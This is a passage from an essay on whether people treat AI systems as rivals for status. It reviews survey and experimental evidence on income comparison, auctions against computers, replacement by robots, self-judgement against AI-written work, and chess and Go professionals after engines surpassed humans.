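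### Whom people compare their incomes with

Researchers who study income comparisons have usually assumed a reference group, such as people of the same age or in the same region, and then tested whether that group's income affects wellbeing. Clark and Senik (2009), in *Who Compares to Whom?*, instead used data from the 2006–07 European Social Survey, which asked people directly about income comparison in two questions. They analysed answers from about 19,000 working-age people in paid work in 18 countries.

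When asked whose income they would be most likely to compare with their own, 36.3% of European respondents chose work colleagues, 14.9% friends, 5.8% family members and 7.1% others. The remaining 35.9% said they didn't compare. Among those who named a group, 57% named colleagues. Local comparison also appears outside Europe. Clark and Senik cite a survey of Chinese households in which two thirds of respondents said they mainly compared themselves with people in their own village.

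People tend to compare themselves with those they have contact with. Self-employed people, who often have no colleagues, were less likely to compare themselves with colleagues and less likely to compare at all. People who often met others socially were more likely to pick friends. Those without internet access attached less importance to comparing incomes, and those who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays compared more, especially with "others". These last two results are only correlations, but they fit the idea that a reference group can expand to include people seen only on a screen. If daily contact brings somebody into the group, AI systems that people talk to every day are better candidates than Festinger's hypothesis suggests.

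The survey also asked how important it was to people to compare their incomes, on a scale from 0 to 6. A quarter answered "not at all important", and 28% chose 4 or above. After adjusting for income, country and other characteristics, people at the top of the scale were 0.55 points less happy, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people at the bottom. In the same regression, a tenfold difference in household income went with almost exactly the same difference in happiness. Clark and Senik say they can't determine whether comparing incomes makes people less happy or unhappy people compare more.

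People who compared themselves with colleagues were happier than those who compared themselves with friends, by 0.13 points. One explanation is that a colleague's raise provokes envy but also gives the observer hope of earning more later. Clark and Senik couldn't rule out that colleagues are instead less well off than the people others compare themselves with. If the first explanation is correct, comparison with AI rivals would be unpleasant, because an AI system's growing fortune would provoke envy but usually give people no such hope.

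The best-known evidence on neighbours comes from Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), which used a national survey that followed 8,944 Americans living in couples between 1987 and 1994. Luttmer linked their happiness, on a scale from 1 to 7, to average earnings in their area. At a given income, people with higher-earning neighbours were less happy, and a rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as a similar fall in one's own income. The effect was stronger among people who socialised more with their neighbours. Because the survey interviewed the same people more than once, Luttmer could also rule out some other explanations, such as unhappy people moving to rich areas. He describes the evidence that people really care about relative consumption as suggestive.

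The areas in Luttmer's study had at least 100,000 inhabitants each, so most of the people in them weren't neighbours in the usual sense, and the result changes with the size of the area. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) combined Gallup data on Americans' wellbeing and health with median incomes for ZIP codes and metropolitan areas. Having richer people in the same ZIP code was associated with better wellbeing and health, but having richer people in the wider region was associated with worse. Besides causing envy, other people's income can improve public services, raise prices and change what people expect for their own future. For example, the main local effect of wealth may be good schools, while the main regional effect may be high rents. Luttmer's estimate therefore probably mixes comparison with other effects, and it can't establish that the nearest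 people are always the most painful rivals.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that most people rank themselves against the whole world's distribution of wealth. Respondents did not report comparing themselves even with the few very rich people who already own a large part of it, except perhaps some of the 7.1% who chose "others". They probably wouldn't compare themselves with an AI system that was merely rich and far away either.

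The studies can't show whether people would compare themselves with an AI system they had regular contact with. The card that respondents chose from listed only human groups, and no machine earned an income in 2006. Luttmer likewise could only estimate the effect of neighbours whose earnings he had data on. The surveys do show that contact matters when people compare themselves with other humans, and people have more contact with a chatbot they use at their desk than with a billionaire on another continent.

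## Competing with and losing to machines: the experiments

Experiments can test more directly than surveys whether people treat machines as rivals. Participants face a human rival in one condition and a machine in another, while the task stays the same. Economists have run many such experiments since the 1960s, mostly to find out why people behave as they do towards each other rather than to study how they respond to machines.

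### Overpaying to beat a person

In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. Oil companies bidding for drilling rights are roughly in this position. Each estimates how much oil there is, and the company with the highest estimate, which is probably too high, tends to win. A bidder who doesn't allow for this will often pay more than the item is worth, which economists call the winner's curse.

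Van den Bos and colleagues (2008) had people bid in auctions of this kind against other people or against computers. The winner's curse appeared when the rivals were human, but bids were close to the rational level when the rivals were computers. *Cost-benefit analysis*, an article on competition, also reports this result. Van den Bos and colleagues concluded that people value beating other people, but not computers, and will lose money to do it. They doubted that poor arithmetic was the cause, because people still overpaid against human rivals when they didn't have to work out the right bid themselves.

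If they are right, this is good evidence that only humans count as rivals, since the participants gave up money and didn't just answer a questionnaire. It wouldn't quite show that people hold a positional value, because someone might want to be known as a winner for the later benefits. Van den Bos and colleagues described people as paying for the future value of a victory.

A follow-up experiment, *Pyrrhic victories*, tested whether a more competitive setting would lead people to overbid more. Participants in a setting that involved the Stanford–Berkeley rivalry bid higher than a control group, and both groups learned to bid better at about the same rate. The evidence for the difference in bids is fairly weak, since it was significant only on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. Still, the direction of the difference fits the idea that overbidding depends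 on who the rival is, and the rivals were human in both groups.

### Were the computers just easier to understand?

People may also bid better against a computer because they find it easier to predict. A bidder who knows exactly what a program will do only has to work out the best reply, but one facing strangers must first guess how they will behave. Koch and Penczynski (2015), in *The Winner's Curse*, studied this difficulty in an experiment with 182 participants at the University of Mannheim. Their findings suggest another explanation for the 2008 result, although they weren't testing it.

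Their auction had two bidders. One received a signal 3 units above the item's true value and the other a signal 3 units below it, and neither knew which they had. If both bid their signals, the one with the high signal wins the item but overpays by 3 units. The rules allowed bids as low as 8 units below a bidder's signal, and in equilibrium both bid that minimum. The bidder with the high signal then pays 5 units less than the item is worth, so each bidder earns 2.5 units on average.

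Koch and Penczynski changed the opponent in one comparison and the rules in another. Participants knew that the computer opponent always bid its signal, so their best reply was to bid just under 6 units below their own signal. In the rewritten game, the opponent could still be human, but players no longer had to work out what winning implied about the item's value. They knew from the rules that if the two bids were less than 6 units apart, either player might win, but the winner would get an item with the lower of two possible values. The equilibrium was still to bid as low as possible.

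| Game and opponent | Average bid relative to signal or average value | Average payoff | Winners who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction against a human | −1.80 | −0.56 | 61% |
| Auction against a computer | −3.37 | 0.17 | 45% |
| Rewritten game against a human | −4.00 | 0.55 | 32% |
| Rewritten game against a computer | −5.00 | 0.81 | 13% |

Fifty people played the auction first and another 46 started with the rewritten game. In both games, people bid lower against the computer, even though the best bid against it was higher than the equilibrium bid against a human. This matches the 2008 experiment. But rewriting the rules lowered bids at least as much as replacing the human opponent did. If people overpaid mainly to beat someone, most of the overpayment should have remained after the rules changed, since there was still a person to beat.

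The order of play suggests the same thing. Another 44 people played the auction against the computer before they faced a human. Of the 19 who found roughly the best reply to the computer, only two then bid less than 3 below their signal against a human, a range in which a lower bid is always at least as good. Of the 27 people who faced a human first and later found roughly the best reply to the computer, 17 had bid in that range against the human. A wish to beat people doesn't obviously explain why practice against a computer should help so much. But the practice mostly helped people who already understood the game, and the difference in average bids against humans (−2.60 with practice, −1.80 without) wasn't statistically significant.

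None of this rules out a desire to win. Even with the rewritten rules, the average bid against a human was 4 units above the equilibrium. Uncertainty about the opponent can't fully justify losing money, because a bidder who expects the other side to overbid should sometimes bid a little above the equilibrium, but never so high that they expect a loss. People who have been told how to bid and still overpay must either be failing to apply the advice or getting something else out of winning. They may well value beating other people, but the gap between bids against humans and bids against computers measures this poorly, because some of the gap probably comes from confusion about what the humans will do.

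Other auction experiments have given mixed results. March (2019) reviewed 90 studies with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, and later published a version as *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021). He lists three auction studies from between 1987 and 2010 that found little difference between human and computer opponents. He also cites an experiment on a Tullock contest, in which players spend money to improve their chance of winning a prize. People overspend in these contests too, but the desire to beat others didn't appear to be the reason.

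One study in March's review comes closer to changing only the rival. Teubner and colleagues (2015) programmed computer bidders to repeat bids that people had made in an earlier session. Participants knew only that they were facing computers. Compared with people bidding against humans, they were less physically aroused, their arousal was less closely related to their bids, and they bid less. The computers were not actually easier opponents, but participants may still have expected them to be. The lower arousal could also mean either that losing to a computer hurts less or that the contest is less exciting.

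Expecting machines can change people's behaviour even when none are present. March describes an experimental asset market by Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) in which all the traders were human. One group knew this, and the other thought some traders might be computers. Price bubbles were smaller in the second group. A likely reason is that traders will pay too much for an asset only if they expect someone else to pay even more, and they may not expect a computer to do that. This would explain the smaller bubbles even if people felt no differently about losing to a machine than to a person.

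An auction in which expectations about the rival's bids don't matter would be a better test of whether people value beating other people. *A comparison of reward processing during Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and Vickrey auctions* describes a suitable pair. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, whatever anyone else does. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak version works the same way, except that the rival is a random number generator. If people who understood both auctions still bid more against humans, difficulty predicting the rival couldn't explain it.

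### How losing to a person feels

Brain-imaging studies also find stronger reactions to human rivals. According to *Cost-benefit analysis*, Zink and colleagues (2008) found that the brain networks that evaluate outcomes were more active when people competed against another person than against a computer. The article adds that humans and monkeys pay more attention and act faster when their opponent belongs to their own species. The extra brain activity might therefore reflect closer attention rather than concern about rank, although people presumably pay more attention to rivals who matter to them.

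*How social cognition can inform social decision making* describes a 2008 study by Delgado and colleagues in which participants bid in an auction against another person or played a lottery game against a computer. In both, they had to pick a higher number than their opponent. They could win money or points, and the points counted towards a final ranking of all participants. Activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in processing rewards, was lower when participants lost the auction than when they lost the lottery. The researchers suggested that people may overbid because they fear losing a social competition.

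This result is closer to status than most auction results, since the points were useful only for raising someone's place in the ranking. But the auction and the lottery differed as games as well as in the opponent, and it is easier to blame a lottery loss on luck. The result shows that people respond differently to a social loss than to a loss in a game of chance, but not that they would have responded differently to losing the same auction to a computer.

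### Losing a job to a machine

Most people rarely bid against a computer in an auction, but losing work to a machine is a familiar worry. Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, studied how people feel about being replaced this way. Reynolds (2019), in *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, reports almost 2,000 participants from Europe and North America, while the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports over 2,000 across 11 scenario studies and surveys.

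Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes a basic experiment in which people read about a company that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either other people or robots. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consider the choice as an observer or as one of the employees who would lose their jobs. Of the observers, 67% preferred that the company hire other people. Only 40% of those who imagined losing their own job preferred this, so most of them would rather be replaced by a robot.

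Other studies in the series asked how sad, angry or frustrated people would feel, and found the same pattern. People were more upset by someone else losing a job to a robot than to a human, but more upset by losing their own job to a human than to a robot. The Technical University of Munich reports that the effects also appeared among people who had recently become unemployed. According to Big Think, about a third of the 296 manufacturing workers in a separate survey expected technology to replace them soon, but they still preferred robots to human replacements.

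Granulo and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different threats posed by robots and human replacements. People saw replacement by a robot as less threatening to their identity and self-worth than replacement by another person, but more threatening to their economic future. A human replacement might be someone much like them who is better at the job. People don't compare themselves with a robot in the same way, but its advantage may be permanent. Rotterdam School of Management describes the economic worry as one of skills becoming obsolete, which practice would not fix. When people thought about their own jobs, the threat to self-worth weighed more heavily than the economic one.

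These two threats correspond to the two parts of wellbeing in the earlier formula, v for what a person has and g for their standing. A robot that takes someone's job reduces v by cutting their income. It can also reduce g without being a rival, because the worker is now poorer relative to other humans and may lose the esteem that came with the job. On the human-only reading, that is a loss of status, and it would be the same if the job had disappeared. The worker mostly seems to escape the further feeling that the robot has beaten them.

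Fear of AI in the workplace is weak evidence that people see AI as a status rival. Even if a survey found that most workers feel threatened by machines, they might fear only for their pay. Such workers have a strong reason to want a secure income, which could come from retraining or from a share in what the machines produce. They may have no reason to care whether humans as a group own more than AI systems do, except as a means to that income.

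People might also prefer losing their job to a robot rather than to another person because of how they rank among humans. Suppose a job pays 50 and an unemployed person gets 20. If another person takes the job, that person has 50 and the worker who lost it has 20. If a robot takes it, the worker and the person who would otherwise have been hired both have 20. Someone who cares about their standing among people like themselves is better off losing the job to the robot, as long as they don't compare themselves with its owner. This explanation and the one about self-worth both treat the human replacement as the rival. They differ on whether the worker minds more that someone else gets the money or that the employer chose someone else.

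Another possibility is that people care about what the replacement reveals about their ability. An employer who hires someone else to do the same work may have judged that the first worker wasn't good enough, while one who buys a robot may only have judged that robots are cheaper. This fits Goethals and Darley's idea that people learn most about their ability from rivals who resemble them in other relevant ways. It also fits the Technical University of Munich's report that people felt less threatened by a human replacement who relied on technology such as AI. If the replacement's success comes from software, it is weaker evidence that they are more talented.

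Still, 40% of people preferred to lose their own job to a human rather than a robot. Much of the research also asked people to imagine a loss, and in 2019 they would have pictured something like a production-line machine or office software. If AI systems replaced a whole profession, rather than one worker in a story, the economic threat would be greater, and it isn't clear that the threat to self-worth would still outweigh it.

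### Racing a robot for money

Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues, in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots* (2019), had 60 participants each compete against a robot arm for money. The participant and the robot sat opposite each other. Both counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of 20 characters, then put a block in the bin marked with the right number. They competed in ten two-minute rounds, with prizes between $0.10 and $3.80. The experimenters varied the robot's speed so that its score ranged from about 5 to about 45, while people usually scored around 20.

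A lottery decided who won each prize. A participant who scored h against a robot that scored r had a probability of winning of

q = (h − r + 50)/100

so someone with 20 points had a 65% chance against a robot with 5 points and a 25% chance against a robot with 45. Each extra point added one percentage point to the chance of winning, however fast the robot was. A person who cared only about expected winnings and the effort of counting letters would therefore work equally hard against a fast robot and a slow one.

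In fact, people did slightly less when the robot did better. Kshirsagar and colleagues call this a discouragement effect, and it was small but statistically significant. Their explanation is that people compare what they win with what they might have won, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. If M is the prize and λ says how much more losses count, the value of a chance q of winning is

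qM + q(1 − q)M − λq(1 − q)M

before subtracting the cost of effort. If λ is 2, for example, one more point is worth only half of M/100 to someone with a 25% chance, but 1.3 times M/100 to someone with a 65% chance. When the odds are poor, an extra point raises hopes that will probably be disappointed. When they are good, it makes disappointment less likely.

This explanation doesn't involve feeling inferior to the robot. It would work just as well if a dial set the odds instead of the robot, and an earlier experiment by Gill and Prowse found the same kind of discouragement between two human competitors. People may therefore give up against a superior machine because extra effort no longer seems worth it, without treating the machine as a rival for status.

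The participants' ratings of themselves are harder to explain in this way. After each round, they rated their confidence in their ability to do the task well. The better the robot performed, the less confident they were, and the less they liked the robot. This looks like the contrast effect that Gerber and colleagues found with human comparisons. The comparison was hard to avoid, since every five seconds a robotic voice read out the participant's chance of winning.

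This experiment had no human competitor, so it can't show whether losing to a person would have lowered confidence more. It doesn't contradict the job studies, which found only that machines threaten people's self-worth less than humans do. Confidence at counting letters also matters much less than a career. The financial stakes seem to have affected how people felt about the robot, too. In a later version of the experiment, participants expected to earn more when the robot did well, and the negative effects on effort and attitudes shrank and may even have reversed.

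### Machines with nothing to gain

The main limitation of most of these experiments is that the machines had no apparent stake in winning. A computer bidder in a laboratory doesn't spend its profits and has no reputation to build. If people don't mind losing to it, that may be because it's a machine or because its victory has no consequences for anyone. Unlike these programs, an AI system that owned property could use its winnings to outbid people for other things, and this is the difference that matters for humanity's share of resources.

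March explains that economists often use computer players to remove social motives from an experiment. Since the computer receives no money, people should have no reason to envy it when it does well or to feel guilty about taking advantage of it. In public good games, where each player can keep their money or pay into a fund that benefits the group, contributions are typically about 50% lower when the other players are computers. Researchers have taken this to mean that about half of what people normally contribute comes from social motives and the rest from confusion about the game.

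Most of the programs were also simple. In about half of the studies March reviewed, the computer followed a strategy that economic theory recommends, and researchers usually told participants in detail how it would behave. They did this to control the experiment, but people rarely know this much about a human rival or a modern AI system. March found that people generally acted more selfishly and more rationally with computers than with each other. He also noted that few of the studies were designed to show how people respond to machines.

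At least one result suggests that it matters who gets the machine's money. Yamakawa and Okano (2016) found that people contributed more to a public good when another participant received a computer player's earnings. Envy could work the same way. People who don't mind losing to a program that earns nothing might mind if its winnings went to their neighbour, though they would then envy the neighbour rather than the program.

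The social motives that disappear when people deal with machines include kind ones as well as competitive ones. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with another human or an AI agent, and found that people were less inclined to cooperate with the AI. Someone who treats an AI worse than a person may be competing with it, or may just feel no obligation towards it. Selfish behaviour towards machines therefore doesn't show rivalry without further evidence, such as people paying to reduce the machine's winnings when they gain nothing by it.

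People also seem to care less about how they perform alongside machines. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine*, had people complete a task in sequence with either other humans or robots. Those who worked with robots performed worse, although the financial incentives were the same. March reports that the difference was largest when the team shared its pay, so part of the reason may be that people didn't want to let a human teammate down. People may also work harder around someone they want to impress, and they don't want to impress a robot. If so, people leave machines out of status competition both as rivals and as judges.

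Conversational AI might change these results, because people can talk to it and may think it has goals. Newer experiments have begun to use it, but so far they have examined trust more than rivalry. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports on research led by Fabian Dvorak at the University of Konstanz into how conversational AI affects cooperation between people when it acts on someone's behalf. That person still has something to gain or lose, which removes one weakness of the older experiments. But if people react badly, they may be reacting to the person's decision to let a machine act for them. Testing whether people see the AI itself as a rival would require an experiment in which the AI keeps what it wins.

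## Judging one's own ability against AI, in experiments and in chess and Go

People may measure themselves against an AI after only seeing something it has made, even if it hasn't won anything. Reich and Teeny tested this between June 2024 and February 2025 in seven main and four supplementary experiments with a total of 6,801 participants. In the main experiments on creative work, people saw a joke, drawing, poem, story or cartoon caption and learned that its author was either a generative AI or another survey-taker. The work was identical in both cases, so only the supposed author could explain a difference in how people then rated themselves.

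In the story experiment, 400 Americans read a short story about rain that brought a town both excitement and sickness. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were that they could have come up with a better one. Those who thought an AI had written it averaged 5.00, against 3.90 for those who thought a person had, a standardised difference of 0.67. When offered the chance to write a story of their own, 23.5% of the AI group wanted to, compared with 14.5% of the other group.

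The same pattern appeared with every kind of creative work, but not with a paragraph of facts about rain.

| Work shown | Average confidence, AI author | Average confidence, human author | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
| Cartoon caption | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph | 3.05 | 3.03 | about 0 |

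The extra confidence wasn't necessarily deserved. The poem was by Robert Frost. In the caption experiment, people then wrote captions themselves. Those in the AI group thought theirs were funnier, but three raters who didn't know which group anyone was in found no difference.

Reich and Teeny's explanation is that people think AI is worse than humans at creative work and about as good at summarising facts. Participants' ratings of the authors fit this explanation. The comparison also depends on people seeing AI as similar enough to themselves. In Kellogg Insight's *Knock Knock. Who's There?* (2025), Teeny illustrates this by saying that watching his two-year-old daughter struggle with a puzzle doesn't make him think he is exceptionally good at puzzles.

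People may instead have ignored AI authors altogether, which would fit the view that they compare themselves only with other humans. A decent story by another survey-taker would then lower their confidence, while the same story by an AI would leave it unchanged, so the AI group would again be more confident. The figures in the table can't rule this out because none of the main experiments had a group that saw no work at all.

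Other results make it unlikely that people ignored the AI authors. If they had, the AI group should also have been more confident after the factual paragraph, and it wasn't. In two supplementary experiments with 800 people each, Reich and Teeny described the author as having more or less emotional depth, or more or less authenticity. People were less confident when told the author had more of these qualities, and this was equally true of AI and human authors. If people hadn't been comparing themselves with the AI, these descriptions of it should not have affected their confidence.

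So people compare their abilities with an AI's, and the strict view that they compare themselves only with other humans is wrong about ability. But comparison with an AI can make them feel more able, or at least hurt less than comparison with a person. This is similar to the earlier example, where adding 9,000 poor AI systems to the reference group put even the poorest human far above the average.

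This is fairly strong evidence, since the samples were large and Reich and Teeny preregistered six of the seven main experiments. But it covers only immediate reactions among Americans and Britons in surveys that took one to three minutes. The main question, whether participants could have done better, also prompted them to make the comparison. The experiments therefore show that people can readily judge their own ability against an AI's, but not how often they do so unprompted.

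### When the AI turns out to be better

The flattering effect depends on a low opinion of AI's creative ability, which may not last. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 296 amateurs and 180 people who worked in creative industries design computer games by instructing an AI coding agent. Each designer earned what another participant was willing to pay for the game. Some designers also watched an AI design a game on its own and predicted what buyers would pay for it.

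Before they saw the AI's idea, amateurs expected its game to fetch 9 cents less than their own, and professionals expected 17 cents less. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea, before playing the game. The market tests supported the change. In the first, buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs', and in a later one the AI also beat the professionals.

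Reich and Teeny found no significant link between people's familiarity with AI and their confidence after seeing its work, so knowing about AI in general may do little to change people's opinion of its creativity. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants changed their minds within minutes when they saw AI do the same task they had just done, with money at stake. If that happens widely, comparing themselves with AI will lower people's confidence in their creative ability rather than raise it.

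Watching the AI may have hurt designers' pride. Afterward, they made games that buyers rated as more fun, creative and polished, but their pride in their own games fell by 0.14 standard deviations. They were also willing to pay less to have their game on a public website. Both results were borderline (p = 0.05) and came from a longer list of outcomes, and enjoyment didn't change significantly. Nobody watched a more talented human at work, so it is unclear whether that would have hurt their pride more. Their pride could also have fallen because the job now looked easy to automate, even if they didn't feel outranked.

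Losing to an AI may affect how people treat it afterwards. In *Can Superior AI Performance in Unrelated Tasks Reduce People's Willingness to Collaborate*, Asbach, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 797 participants to a human or an AI counterpart that had done as well as they had or better. According to *Emotionless competition at work* (2025), an account of the experiment by the Berlin research institute HIIG, participants imagined they had just finished a poker tournament. They then said how willing they would be to work with the same counterpart on an unrelated task.

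People generally preferred the AI to the human as a partner, but they trusted it less if it had beaten them. They doubted its goodwill, its integrity and even its competence. HIIG attributes this to envy and threatened self-esteem, which lead people to withdraw from whoever has outdone them, as Tesser's model predicts. Part of the distrust may have a simpler explanation, since a player who wins at poker is probably good at bluffing. Bluffing doesn't explain why a winner would seem less competent, so wounded pride may still have contributed. But the defeat was imaginary, and people may not react to a real one as they expect.

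Longer contact with an AI can feel less competitive. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, a 2026 study of physical activity, reports that participants with an AI peer used it as a benchmark but found it "difficult to experience as real competition".

The evidence from classrooms is weaker because it comes from surveys. Wang, Liu and Huang (2026) surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China for *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*. Students who compared their abilities with AI more often were more anxious about losing future jobs to it (a correlation of 0.52), but they were also keener to learn to use it (0.50). The more anxious students were, the less they thought their profession was worth, while those keener to learn valued it more.

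Wang and colleagues estimated these paths separately. In standardised units, more comparison was associated with a perceived value of the profession that was 0.25 lower through anxiety, 0.15 higher through motivation to learn, and 0.33 higher independently of both. The total was about 0.23 higher, so the students who compared themselves with AI most tended to think slightly better of their profession. The data are from a single point in time, and anxiety may lead students to compare just as easily as comparing makes them anxious.

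Interviews with another 20 students suggest why the overall association could be positive. One had spent two and a half hours on a news story, and AI then produced three versions in seconds. "I had to admit that it performed better than I did", the student said. Others responded by putting more weight on work such as checking sources, understanding local audiences and taking responsibility for what they published. This may be an accurate view of journalists' role, but it is also one of the defences that Tesser's model predicts.

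*It's better than me*, a survey published in a journal for student researchers, is weak evidence that using AI doesn't harm self-esteem. It found no significant correlation between AI use and performance-related self-esteem in a convenience sample of 121 adults, but a sample that small had a good chance of detecting only correlations of about 0.25 or larger. The survey also measured how often people used AI, and people can use a tool every day without comparing themselves with it.

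### Chess and Go after the machines won

These studies were short, and most of the participants had little of their identity at stake. Chess and Go provide evidence over a longer period. Machines have outplayed the best humans at chess for about two decades and at Go for about one, and professionals in both games have built their lives around being good at them.

Chess players mostly stopped treating engines as opponents. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) notes that once engines overtook the best humans, playing against them became less fun and less instructive. Developers responded by weakening the engines enough for ordinary players to compete. This fits Festinger's hypothesis that people lose interest in comparison as the gap in ability grows. An engine on a phone can now beat Magnus Carlsen, the five-time world champion, but his fame comes from his results against other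 people.

*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes experts using engines as sparring partners by the early 2000s, to test openings and look for mistakes in their own games. *AI-powered mechanisms as judges* (2022) reports that top players now study with engines to gain an edge over each other, and proposes using engines to break ties between human players. One player it cites had learned a great deal from the newer engines and thought some of his colleagues had used them badly. In all these roles, engines help determine how humans rank against each other but are not ranked themselves.

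Something similar may be happening outside chess. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) argues that people tend to count their skill with AI as part of their own ability, so they compare what they can do with AI to what others can do with it. On this view, the rival is another person, such as a colleague who writes better prompts.

Chess ratings show how completely a ranking can leave machines out. Under the standard Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

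1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Someone who is 200 points ahead should score about 0.76 points per game. If engines teach everybody to play better by the same amount, d stays the same and nobody's rating needs to change. Players have improved in absolute terms but not relative to each other, like the humans in the opening case who all became ten times richer.

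There is some evidence that this has happened. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examines the period after autumn 2020, when neural networks greatly improved publicly available chess engines. The share of classical games that ended in a draw rose by about four percentage points. Draws are more common between stronger players, but ratings had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Games at a given rating had come to resemble earlier games at higher ratings, especially among lower-rated players. The pandemic came at about the same time, so better engines may not fully explain these changes.

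Go provides more direct evidence of improvement. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions rose significantly after 2016 and 2017, when programs overtook the best humans, perhaps partly because players tried more new moves. The people who raced a robot arm for money put in less effort when it was far ahead. Go professionals had less reason to do that, because their prizes still depended on beating other people.

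Go's public standing seems to have survived too, though the evidence is thin. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, reports that Go became even more popular in Korea after AlphaGo's victory. But the article gives no figures, and it appeared on the blog of Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind. The Korea Herald's *On this day in Korea* reports that Korea's Go association also gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan, the highest professional grade. This didn't displace anybody, since any number of players can be 9-dan.

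People haven't entirely lost interest in contests with machines. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports a rare human success. Whether the win shows greater playing strength depends on the terms of the match, since a handicap can let the weaker side win. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, a course about a match between a leading Korean professional and an engine, uses the line "Humanity strikes back?" That idea evidently still excites Go fans, even if professionals make their living by beating each other.

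### Lee Sedol

The best-known player to take AI's superiority hard is Lee Sedol, who lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired in 2019. Clawdio's blog post *AlphaGo at Ten* quotes him calling AI an opponent that "cannot be defeated". Taken literally, this fits the mixed reading, in which Lee could still have become the best human player, but that was no longer enough because AI was better than him.

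His other remarks suggest a different kind of loss. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*, he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game, and he told the New York Times in 2024 that people's awe for creativity and originality had largely vanished since AI appeared. The newspaper also reports him saying that he had learned Go as something academic and artistic, and that AI made him question whether it was really so valuable. He repeated the point in 2026, telling MIT Technology Review that copying moves from an answer key is "no longer art", as quoted in a forum thread by smatovic (2026), *Article*.

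A person could feel all of this without caring about rank. If Lee thought of Go as a search for the best moves, a machine that finds them faster would make the search seem pointless even if nobody compared him with it. But he was also extremely competitive, and he may not have separated the loss of purpose from the loss of rank. His case shows that a machine's superiority can end someone's attachment to a career, but it isn't clear evidence that status was the reason.

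Lee's attitude to AI has also changed. ZDNet Korea's *AI에게 지고 웃은 이세돌, '먼저 온 미래'를 껴안다* describes how he lost in March 2026 to a Go program he had made in half an hour with an AI agent. He smiled, praised its speed and called AI a partner, not an opponent. Tesser's model would predict this change. Lee no longer stakes his pride on winning at Go, and he had made the program himself, so its success could reflect well on him. If the model is right, AI most hurts people who still practise the skill, and the pain may ease once they give it up or start working with AI. But Lee's remarks were also gracious things to say in public, and he is only one player. Many other professionals lost the same claim to be the best and kept playing.

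### Games and markets

Chess and Go players keep their standing partly because the rules keep machines out. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* recounts how three titled members of the French team cheated at the 2010 Chess Olympiad while a master in France followed the games with a strong engine. A player who secretly uses an engine's moves is cheating, however good the moves are. Most markets don't have similar barriers now, though people might set them up. A translation agency, for example, can use software to undercut a human translator without breaking any rule.

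Buyers don't necessarily protect human producers either. Conlon and Schwardmann told some buyers whether a person or an AI had designed each game and didn't tell others. On average, uninformed buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games and informed buyers offered 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The informed buyers later recalled the designer correctly for 93% of the games, so they had noticed who designed them but didn't care enough to pay more for a human's.

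Chess fans care whether the players are human, because they want to watch a contest between people. A champion's income depends on that audience, while a game designer's depends on customers who want a good game. Conlon and Schwardmann doubt that their results extend to music and books, where a few stars earn most of the money and buyers may care more about who made the work. Chess is therefore a fair guide to jobs in which the human is part of what people pay for, but a poor guide to the much larger number of jobs in which customers only want the result.

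Wealth also differs from skill at a game because it can buy other things. A chess engine can't use its higher rating to take anything from grandmasters, but an AI system with more money than any human could outbid people for land. If a magazine left AI systems off its list of the richest people, the people on it would keep their ranks, as chess players do, but they would still lose land auctions to the AI systems.

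Chess is even less reassuring about what would happen if AI systems gained power, because people still control the game. They run the federations, write the rules, pay for the prizes and decide which players to admire. Engines play better than humans but have no say in how the game is organised. If AI systems owned most of the world's resources, humans might still rank themselves only against each other, but they might need the AI systems' permission to exclude them from some contests.

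## Whether people care about the rank of humanity as a species

When chess engines surpassed every human, players kept their places in the human rankings, but humans were no longer the best chess players on Earth. Someone who has never played, and so has no rating to lose, might still mind that. On the species reading, people care about this kind of loss. Their complaint is fraternalistic in Runciman's sense, with humanity as the group.

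The earlier formula for wellbeing, v(x) + g(x/m), has no place for such a concern, so it needs another term:

v(x) + g(x/m) + w(s)

Here m is the average holding among humans only, and s is humanity's standing against AI. If people judge standing by wealth, s is humanity's combined share of all wealth. The species reading is true of someone if w rises with s, meaning they prefer humanity to stand higher for its own sake, even if their own wealth and place among humans stay the same. In the opening case, x rises tenfold, x/m doesn't change and s falls from 100% to 10%, so w is the only term that gets worse.

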